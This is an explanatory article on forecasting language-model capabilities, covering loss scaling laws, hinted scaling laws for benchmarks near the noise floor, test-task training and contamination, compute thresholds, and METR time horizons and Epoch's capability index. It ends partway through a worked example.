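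Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. Microsoft measured these losses on its own weighted mixture of texts, so they are not comparable with those of Chinchilla or Delphi.

The company's ladder had five smaller models with an estimated 0.7 to 7 billion active parameters. All five matched MAI-Base-2 in training tokens per active parameter (625) and in how much they repeated their training data. The largest used about 1/130 of MAI-Base-2's compute.

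Bu and colleagues, who work at Meta, used this ladder to forecast the whole course of the large run instead of only its end. Their method relies on an earlier finding that the loss curves of different models coincide after suitable rescaling:

1. Express progress in each run as a number x that goes from 0 to 1, after leaving out an initial period in which the loss behaves differently.
2. Subtract a fitted constant, the offset, from the loss, and divide the result by its value at the end of the run. The curves of all the models now nearly coincide. Call the common curve Φ(x).
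3. Predict the large model's final loss with the scaling law.
4. Calculate the loss at any point of the run as offset + Φ(x) × (final loss − offset).

For example, if the offset is 0.70, the predicted final loss is 0.80 and Φ is 1.3 halfway through training, the predicted loss at that point is 0.70 + 1.3 × 0.10 = 0.83.

They fitted the common curve to the five small runs and the first 3 of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints, all taken before 23% of its training was complete. The forecast differed from the loss at the other checkpoints by 0.34% on average and 0.68% at most. It was within 0.3% of the final loss, an error of about 0.0024. That is less than 2% of the fall in loss that Microsoft's law predicts between the largest of the small models and MAI-Base-2.

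Since Φ is 1 at the end of every run, the method's prediction of the final loss is the value from Microsoft's law. The early checkpoints affect only the predicted path towards that value, so the accuracy of the final prediction depends on Microsoft's fit and not on the checkpoints. If Microsoft included MAI-Base-2 when it fitted the law, the prediction matched the final loss partly because the law had been fitted to it. Bu and colleagues also made their forecast after the run had finished.

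They tested the method more directly on models they had trained themselves. Using runs with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters, they predicted the entire loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model with an average error of 0.16%. The error rose to 1.06% when they kept the initial period and used the irreducible loss as the offset, as in an earlier version of the method. A seemingly technical change to the formula thus greatly affected the accuracy of forecasts from the same training runs.

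Bu and colleagues advise using the method with models of at least 2 billion parameters if each trains on 20 tokens per parameter, and at least 1 billion at 100 tokens per parameter. They also applied it to benchmark scores, including HellaSwag accuracy, and found similar common curves. But HellaSwag scores already improve in fairly small models, and a rescaled curve can't help with a benchmark on which every small model scores close to zero.

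### GSM8K at the noise floor

For example, all the Delphi models below 10²² FLOP solve between 0.5% and 2% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths, while the model with 10²³ FLOP solves 25.9%. The small models are at the benchmark's noise floor, the score below which a weak model cannot be distinguished from one with no ability. Their losses improve steadily, but their scores show almost no trend.

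Marin deals with this by forecasting in two steps. It first predicts a continuous metric, such as the bits per byte of the correct solution, and then predicts accuracy from that metric. The second step needs models that score above the floor, so Marin fits its S-shaped curve to models from other developers. This assumes that accuracy depends on bits per byte in the same way for Delphi as for those models, even though Delphi was trained on different data.

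Van Adrichem and colleagues show that a direct forecast can be badly wrong. They fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the scores of Delphi models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, and it predicted a score 13 points too low for the largest model. Adding all the models up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error by only one point. When they used just the three smallest models, the forecast was too high.

An invented example shows why the direction of the error is so unstable. Suppose a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP solves 1% of the problems and one trained with 10²⁰ FLOP solves 1.5%. An S-shaped curve through these two points gives 5% at 10²³ FLOP. If the second model had solved 3%, the curve would give 47%. Van Adrichem and colleagues used 256 problems, and on a test of that size the difference between 1.5% and 3% is about four problems.

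Part of the floor may also come from the grading. A response counts as correct only if the answer follows a particular marker, so a small model that finds the right number but doesn't put it after the marker gets no credit.

### Hinted scaling laws

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the benchmark easier until small models can solve some of it, and measure how their scores depend on the amount of help. They call the amount of help the hint level, H. At H = 0 the model takes the original test. They tried three ways of giving hints:

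- **Truncation:** The prompt contains the beginning of a correct solution. At H = 0.3 the model sees the first 30% and has to finish the rest.
- **Masking:** The prompt contains the whole solution with some words hidden. At H = 0.3 a random 30% of the words are visible.
- **Logit mixing:** A stronger model, the teacher, influences every token that the small model writes.

In the first two, the researchers remove the final answer from the solution so that the model can't simply copy it.

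Logit mixing adds H times the teacher's logit to the small model's logit for each possible next token. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose that only two tokens are possible. The small model gives the right one a logit of 1 and the wrong one 2, while the teacher gives them 4 and 1. Without a hint, the right token has a probability of 27%. At H = 0.5 the combined logits are 3 and 2.5, which gives 62%, and at H = 1 they are 5 and 3, which gives 88%.

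Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even in models that score almost zero on the original test. With half of the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards solved more than 7% of the problems. Larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones at each hint level. More help also had much the same effect as more compute, so van Adrichem and colleagues could put both into one formula:

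accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(z)), where z = β₁ log₁₀C + β₂H + β₃

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. F is the noise floor, A and B are the upper and lower ends of the curve, and β₁ and β₂ determine how much compute and hints contribute. The researchers fit these constants to small models at all hint levels, then set H to 0 and insert the large model's compute.

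A simple invented case shows where the information comes from. Take A = 1 and no floor (B = F = 0), and suppose that two small models get these scores:

| Training compute (FLOP) | H = 0 | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 0.7% | 27% | 95% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 5% | 73% | 99% |

Both models would have a measured score of zero on an ordinary test, where H = 0. But at H = 2, ten times the compute raises the score from 27% to 73%, which raises z from −1 to 1. So each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to z. For the smaller model, going from H = 1 to H = 2 raises z from −5 to −1, so each unit of hint adds 4. The prediction for the unhinted score of a model with 10²³ FLOP starts from the 10²⁰ model at H = 2, where z is 1. Removing the hints subtracts 8 and multiplying the compute by a thousand adds 6, which gives z = −1, or a score of 27%.

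The calculation works only if a unit of hint is worth the same amount of compute at every scale. Van Adrichem and colleagues checked this by plotting combinations of compute and hint level that give equal accuracy, which lie on parallel straight lines if the assumption holds. With logit mixing on Delphi, the lines were nearly straight and parallel, and the joint formula fitted the scores with an average error of 1.7 points. The lines were less regular for masking and truncation. Across the Delphi ladder and the released models they also studied, the average error was 3.1 points for masking and 3.3 for truncation.

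The type of hint made a large difference to the forecasts for the largest Delphi model:

| Law | Largest compute in the fit (FLOP) | Forecast of the 25.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Without hints | Three smallest budgets | Too high |
| Without hints | 10²⁰ | 13 points too low |
| Without hints | 10²² | 12 points too low |
| Masking alone | Less than a tenth of the target | Much too low |
| Truncation alone | Less than a tenth of the target | Much too high |
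| Logit mixing | 10²⁰ | Within 3 points |

The errors from masking and truncation had opposite signs, so the average of the two forecasts did well, but the errors might not cancel on another ladder. Small Delphi models also can't make much use of written help. Below 10²² FLOP, they solved at most 12% of the problems even when given the whole solution except the answer. A teacher can help these models more because it changes the tokens they write.

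The forecasts from logit mixing were fairly stable. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fit with nine sets of small models, adding one budget at a time, and the average error was 3.3 points. The largest error was 6.6 points, in a forecast from models with at most 0.03% of the target's compute. To get these results, the researchers had to train more models and average three random seeds at every budget below 10²³ FLOP. With only the original runs, which used one seed at most budgets, the average error was 10.2 points.

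The comparison with the ordinary law is not entirely fair, because only the hinted formula includes a floor. Without one, a curve fits the long stretch of scores around 1% as very slow progress, which could explain why the ordinary law's later forecasts were too low. Adding a floor might correct some of this, but there would still be almost no scores above the floor to fit, so hints would probably keep an advantage.

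Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested released, post-trained models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many fields. For these tests they used the average of masking and truncation. Across all the families and benchmarks, including Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

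In the most extreme case, the ordinary law used the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict nearly 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. The main results leave out cases where every model in a family scored zero or every model scored above zero. That is reasonable for a study of the noise floor, but it means that most of the comparisons come from situations where hints can help most. Except for Delphi, the families were not designed as scaling ladders, so the sizes within a family may also differ in their training data or method.

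### What a hinted forecast requires

Truncation and masking need a worked solution to every problem. GSM8K comes with solutions, but AIME and Humanity's Last Exam needed new ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues generated ten correct solutions per problem with more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and used another model to remove the answers. They searched the results for leaked answers and found very few. They could use only 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because a current model had to be able to solve them.

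The method relies on revealing part of a known solution, so it cannot make predictions about tasks that nobody can yet solve. A company can use it to predict when its own models will be able to do something that people or other models already can. A safety team might use it to predict when a model could carry out a known type of cyberattack, since a hint could replay part of a successful attack and let the model finish it. The researchers have not tried this.

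Logit mixing needs a teacher that is better at the task and uses the same tokenizer. Delphi uses the Llama 3 tokenizer, so Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the full solution in its prompt, could serve as the teacher. Most of the released families have their own tokenizers, so van Adrichem and colleagues had to use larger models from the same family. With these teachers, the method failed badly on Qwen2.5, where smaller models scored higher than larger ones at some hint levels.

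This happened because a small model's logits are closer together, so the teacher can override them more easily. At H = 1, when the teacher and the tested model preferred different tokens, the teacher's choice won 51% of the time against the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model. The same value of H therefore helped the weaker model more. One possible remedy is to rescale the teacher's logits to match those of the tested model.

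Hints can also help rank models that are almost equally weak and score near the noise floor. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose seven models that succeeded on between 0.06% and 0.81% of their attempts at AIME problems, and established their true order with 4,096 attempts per problem. One hinted attempt per problem recovered this order about as well as five ordinary attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, with another seven weak models, one hinted attempt did about as well as six ordinary ones.

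The loss on the correct solutions, which can be measured without any attempts, ranked the models less accurately than either method. Its rank correlation with the true order was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 (no better than chance) on Humanity's Last Exam. A continuous metric can therefore give a precise number for every weak model and still put the models in the wrong order. Accuracy is also an imperfect standard, since on Humanity's Last Exam, ranking the models by average accuracy almost completely fails to match ranking them by whether they solve a problem at least once in 50 attempts.

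### Predictions made before and after

The forecasts also differ in how much their makers could have known about the result.

| Forecast | When it was made | Largest share of the target's compute in a small model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | Shortly after the run began | 1/10,000 | Close to the curve |
| GPT-4, HumanEval | Before training ended | 1/1,000 | Very accurate on the 23 problems plotted |
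| Delphi, loss | Before the run | 1/300 | Within 0.2% |
| MAI-Base-2, loss | After the run | 1/130 | Within 0.3% |
| Delphi, GSM8K with hints | After the run | 1/1,000 | Within 3 points |

A forecast made after the result is known can benefit from hindsight even if the target's score is left out of the fit. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not use the largest Delphi model's score to fit their constants, but they chose the form of the law after plotting the hinted scores of the whole ladder, including that model. Researchers also decide which small runs to include, how to grade the answers and which version of a method to emphasise. Even if each choice is sensible, together they can favour the forecast that happened to work.

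Registering a forecast fixes these choices before the result is known, but it doesn't prevent selective reporting unless the forecasters also publish their failures. Whether they do is easier to check for an open project than for a company. A good match also partly reflects the engineers' work during the run, because they will look for a fault and try to correct it if the loss starts to rise above the forecast.

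Nobody has yet reported a hinted forecast made before the model existed. Anyone making one will have to choose the type of hint first, and on Delphi that choice alone could change the forecast from much too low to much too high.

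## Whether newer models are better or better prepared for the tests

In a scaling ladder such as Delphi, one developer trains every model with the same recipe. Published benchmark results, however, come from models that different companies trained on different data. Newer models usually score higher than older ones, even at the same training compute. They may have learned more from that compute, or they may have been trained more on tasks like those in the test. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

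### One scale for many model families

A benchmark's scaling law normally applies to a single family of models, such as Llama 2, which Meta trained in several sizes. Each family needs its own constants, and most have only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable fit. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used about 100 public models instead of training new ones. Their main analysis covers 77 base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag.

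They first looked for weighted combinations of the eight scores that capture most of the differences between models, a method called principal component analysis. A single combination, roughly an average of all eight, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. The other two mainly reflect reasoning and programming. If S is one of these ability scores, the observational scaling law has two parts:

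S = θ log C + ν

logit(task score) = βS + α

The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The constants θ and ν differ between families, while β and α are the same for all of them. Families therefore differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but models with the same ability get the same score on a task, whatever their family.

Within each family, the general ability score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The lines that Ruan and colleagues fitted imply that the families need very different amounts of compute to reach the same score, here 0.3 (the units are arbitrary).

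| Family | Gain in general score from ten times the compute | Compute needed for a score of 0.3 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.43 | 8 × 10²² |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama | 0.38 | 3.0 × 10²³ |
| Falcon | 0.29 | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | about 3 × 10²⁵ |

The last figure is far beyond any existing BLOOM model. Qwen1.5 and Llama 2 differ by a factor of 2.7, so applying the Llama 2 line to Qwen1.5 would overestimate the compute Qwen1.5 needs.

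Ruan and colleagues used the shared part of the law to predict how well GPT-4 would do on tests where a model acts as an agent, taking a series of steps towards a goal. They fitted the law using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, then made the prediction from GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks, so they didn't need its training compute, which OpenAI has kept secret. For the same reason, nobody could have used the forecast to work out in advance how much compute a model like GPT-4 would take.

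The ability scores also come entirely from benchmarks. If a model family's training data contains a lot of practice for those benchmarks, the family will look efficient. This is a real possibility for Qwen1.5, whose developers included examples of instructions and answers in its pretraining data.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this kind of preparation "training on the test task". It includes adding exam-style questions to the training text, rewriting ordinary text as questions and answers, and choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

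Developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports in late 2023. The researchers therefore divided their 56 base models into those from before and after November 2023, and estimated the newer models' lead at equal compute with this formula:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of guessing and c is the value of log C at which scores begin to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead.

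They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. Each model went through the material three times, which took far less compute than pretraining. The table gives the leads in percentage points of accuracy.

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
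| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further fine-tuning of both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Giving older and newer models equal practice removed 93% of the newer models' lead on MMLU and 97% on GSM8K, and what remained was too small to distinguish from zero. In a check shown in the lower half of the table, the researchers gave some practice to copies of the older models, which then outscored the originals by about as much as the newer models had. Further practice for both the copies and the originals removed that lead too.

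Before fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2 at equal compute, and all the Pythia models scored no better than chance. Afterwards, the three families followed very similar curves. Much of Qwen1.5's apparent efficiency may therefore have come from preparation for the tests, at least on these two benchmarks.

The fine-tuning might also erase a real advantage. If newer models are better at maths because they trained on more of it, giving the older ones 600,000 maths problems will help them catch up, but the original difference was still real. Someone who uses a model as released benefits from whatever its developer taught it. The experiment shows that the lead took little training to acquire, and that it is poor evidence of a better way to turn pretraining compute into ability.

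Practice also lowered the compute at which abilities seemed to emerge. With 64,000 practice questions, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise at about a twentieth of the compute, which is roughly the difference between a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and one with 410 million. With only 6,400 questions, the scores began to rise at less than half the compute.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found the same effect in OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, fine-tuning on all the available examples made performance start to rise so early that every saved version of the models was already past that point. Fine-tuning on fewer examples made the rise visible again. Developers who want early warning of an ability could therefore fine-tune small models on the task instead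 of waiting for a larger one to succeed without fine-tuning.

### The best score at a given compute

If practice explains most of the gap between old and new models, the gap should be small among models that have all had plenty of practice. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They asked what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after good post-training. They used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and tested more than 2,000 models themselves.

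For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against log C, so that about 98% of models using the same compute should score below it. The fit penalised a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, which pushed the curve up towards the best results. A curve through the highest scores would have depended too much on a few unusual models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP |
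|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | A mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, with harder questions than MMLU | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set from maths competitions | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard results into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, more new models than intended were above the curve, and IFEval had a smaller shift in the earliest comparison. Most of the newly tested models, which date from April 2024 to March 2026, also scored below the curves. Maths was again the main exception, and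 most of the improvement was among models that had used a lot of compute.

This check is easier to pass than it sounds. If 96% of new models fall below the curve instead of 98%, the error is only 2 points, but twice as many models as intended score above it. A flat line that didn't depend on compute missed the target by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The result is therefore decent evidence that attainable scores on most of these tests didn't change dramatically, but weaker evidence about the exact effect of compute.

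Comparing base and post-trained models supports the idea that preparation matters more for some abilities than others. On MMLU-Pro, base models scored close to the attainable limit, while on maths and IFEval they scored far below it. Base models with more compute also fairly often scored lower than those with less, whereas the best post-trained scores rose much more consistently with compute. This may be because base models differ widely in preparation and post-training reduces some of that difference.

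The curve summarises only what developers have achieved so far, and a new training method could raise the limit at any time.

### Practice and memorised answers

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions themselves, or close copies. Training on the test task uses other questions of the same kind, which can help the model answer new ones. Contamination can raise a benchmark score without any improvement on new questions, because the model may have learned only the answers to the test.

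The most direct check is to search the training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and reworded tasks. This is feasible for a small training set but much harder for trillions of tokens, and outsiders usually can't search a company's training data.

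Reusing old questions makes the problem worse, because a benchmark that contains them can be contaminated on the day it is published. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 42.6% took at least some of their material from earlier benchmarks.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of questions to tell practice from memorisation. Newer models' lead on MMLU shrank to 0.8 points when they were scored on the text of the answers instead of the letter, but they should have kept their lead if they had memorised the answers. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which are usually scored on the answer text, newer models had no significant lead in the usual format, but led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the researchers turned the questions into multiple choice with lettered answers. Contamination is unlikely to help only with a rewritten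 version of a test, so skill with the format is a better explanation.

This check doesn't work for the much larger lead of 19.1 points on GSM8K, which has no lettered options. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) takes a different approach. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to GSM8K in number of steps, size of answers and how many people could solve them.

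Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, and in several families the drop appeared at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word tended to have larger drops, which is consistent with partial memorisation. But the leading models did about equally well on both sets, and all the models could solve many problems they had never seen. Contamination had therefore inflated some scores but wasn't the main reason for them. However, a new set of similar problems can't show whether a model has practised for this kind of test, because a model trained on thousands of grade-school problems should do well on new ones too.

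Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in more advanced models by comparing two maths tests. All the models in their sample came out after MATH-500, but only some came out after AIME 2025, a competition whose problems became public in February 2025. If scores on both tests follow S-shaped curves in compute, their logits should lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. The researchers therefore fitted this equation:

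logit(AIME score) = α + β · logit(MATH-500 score) + γ · (1 if released after AIME, otherwise 0)

If later models had seen the AIME problems in training, γ should be positive. It was positive, but with 90 models the p-value was 0.15, so a shift at least this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. The test doesn't establish contamination or rule out a modest amount. Even a clear shift could have come from later models having had more practice with competition maths.

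Good performance on unseen AIME problems would also be evidence of a fairly narrow ability. Bean and colleagues point out that contestants can't use calculators, so problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score doesn't predict how well it would perform on problems with larger numbers.

### Small new models and large old ones

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at the company Cohere, compared released models to question the value of scale itself. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she points out that Llama-3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She also shows that these are part of a trend. In two years, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 38.59% to 77.15%, and a growing number of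 large models scored below the best small one.

Hooker attributes this to better data, better training methods, and techniques that use extra computation after training. She concludes that the relationship between compute and performance is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support fixed legal thresholds, such as 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act or 10²⁶ in a 2023 US executive order. She accepts that scaling has brought convincing gains, but denies that a larger model is reliably better or more dangerous.

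According to Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, Hooker's new company, Adaption Labs, is betting on smaller models that adapt to each task, based on her argument that ever-larger training runs are bringing diminishing returns.

The usual reply is that scaling laws describe what happens when a developer changes the scale and keeps the training recipe fixed, so they don't imply that every large model will beat every small one. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that the models in the original plots by Kaplan and colleagues shared a dataset and a similar set-up, and differed only in compute, amount of data and size. Ruan and colleagues likewise say that an ordinary compute law is valid only within one model family.

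Hooker's examples also compare models by parameter count, which can differ much more than compute. Falcon 180B has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, Falcon therefore used only about five times the compute. The Chinchilla formula with revised constants, which assumes the same training recipe for both models, still predicts a lower loss for Falcon, 1.93 against 2.02. Llama-3 8B scored higher anyway, which suggests that its recipe, including any practice for the tests, made up for more than a fivefold difference in compute.

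BLOOM is an even clearer example of the older training method, with about two training tokens per parameter, a tenth of what the Chinchilla study recommends. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much developers gained by switching from the 2020 advice to the Chinchilla advice. The two sets of advice give similar efficiency at small scale, but the gap widens as compute grows, so large models trained before the switch would have lost the most efficiency. The estimate assumes that developers followed each set of advice, which is uncertain for many models.

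Preparation for tests probably also exaggerates Hooker's trend. The leaderboard she used included MMLU and GSM8K, where giving older and newer models equal practice removed almost all of the newer models' lead. After adjusting for practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found only about a sixth as much progress in the best scores at a given compute. They still saw a real benefit in the new small models. Llama 3 8B matched Llama 2 70B with similar training compute, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run.

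Zhang and colleagues repeated Hooker's comparison on a later version of the leaderboard and found that the result depends on the task. They estimated the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could attain at the start and end of the period their data covers.

| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Small models already score near the maximum on the maths test, so larger ones have little room to do better. They have more room on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. By the researchers' formula, doubling the size of the latest 13-billion-parameter model would add about 8 points on MMLU-Pro but only 2 on maths. Size therefore still matters where a model has to remember many facts, even with modern post-training.

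The reply defends scaling laws against Hooker's examples but doesn't address her point about regulation. A legal threshold applies to every developer, whatever recipe they use, and stays in force while recipes improve. A model below the threshold may soon be able to do what only models above it can do today. Even developers find it difficult to keep a recipe constant. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that scaling works, but only with very careful engineering. A technically successful model may also not be worth keeping. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws.

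### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a real bug report or feature request and has to change the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. These tasks are much closer to a programmer's daily work than short exercises are, and for a time the benchmark was a standard measure of progress in coding.

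In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing the problems beforehand raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two errors don't simply cancel.

Suppose 10 of 100 tasks have tests that accept only one solution, for example because they require a function name that the task never mentions. An excellent programmer would solve all 100 tasks but score 90%. A model that has memorized the original code would pass the faulty tests too and could score 100%. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect memory instead of skill.

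A large gain on SWE-bench Verified, such as from 20% to 70%, is still evidence that models have become better at small repairs in well-known Python projects, especially if they also improve on newer tasks. But a difference of a few points between two leading models shows very little. A high score also does not show that a model can work on unfamiliar code or write changes that a project's maintainers would accept.

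### Humanity's Last Exam

When Phan and colleagues introduced this benchmark in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model answered 8% of the questions correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

The low starting point was partly deliberate. The organisers accepted questions only if leading models of the time had failed them, so those models were bound to do badly. A new model with the same overall ability but different strengths would have scored higher without being better. This could explain a gain of some points in the first months, but hardly a rise to 74.2%.

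Tools are a more serious complication. A model that can search the web or run calculations has an advantage over one that has to answer from memory, so their scores don't measure quite the same thing. For many uses, a model's ability with tools is what matters. But the rise in scores doesn't measure how much pretraining has improved, because it also reflects post-training, longer reasoning and tools.

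Most of the questions have been public since early 2025, so newer models may also have been trained on some of them or may find discussions of them online. The organisers kept a separate set of questions private to detect this. If a model did much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones, contamination would be the likely reason.

Errors in the questions are now less of a concern. The organisers have released a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. High scores evidently don't depend on the questions the organisers removed, although cleaning up a public test doesn't address contamination.

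The rise in scores is strong evidence that AI systems can now answer many specialist questions that no model could answer in early 2025. It is weaker evidence that they can do research, which requires first finding a question worth asking and often provides no known answer to check the result against.

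## Time horizons and combined capability scores

Most benchmarks can track progress for only a few years because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. No ordinary test covers the full range of models from 2019 to 2026. Two measures are designed to cover it by putting tasks of very different difficulty on one scale. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, times people on each task and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The research institute Epoch AI combines about 50 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Forecasters extend both trends into the future.

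### The 50% time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it used until late 2026 has 228.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people need one hour and four hours, the human time is two hours.
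3. It runs the model on each task six times.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, P, to the human time, t: ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which P is 50%.

Suppose α is 4.2, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes. The model then has an 86% chance of completing a task that takes people 16 minutes, a 50% chance at 128 minutes and a 14% chance at 17 hours. Its 50% horizon is therefore 128 minutes. The model may need much less time than that, because AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

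Tasks that take people about equally long differ a lot in how hard they are for a model, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each task, six independent attempts at a task would all end the same way only 3% of the time.

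### Doubling times and their uncertainty

When METR introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). Growth has since been faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

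METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons now double every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times at the original rate.

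Time-horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress even at the fastest rate. For Mythos Preview it runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that its 228-task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because only five of the tasks take people that long.

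The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. If every human time were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. For example, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

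### Abilities and difficulties in one fit

Epoch AI's index relies on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Its basic idea is that a test result depends on the gap between the ability of whoever takes the test and the difficulty of the test. Epoch AI applies it to whole benchmarks:

expected score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores rise with ability. σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The abilities and difficulties are unknown, so a program searches for the values that best reproduce all the published scores at once.

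This lets researchers compare models that were never run on the same benchmark. In an invented example with a = 1 throughout, model 1 scores 50% on an old benchmark, model 2 scores 95% on the old benchmark and 12% on a new one, and model 3 scores 50% on the new one.

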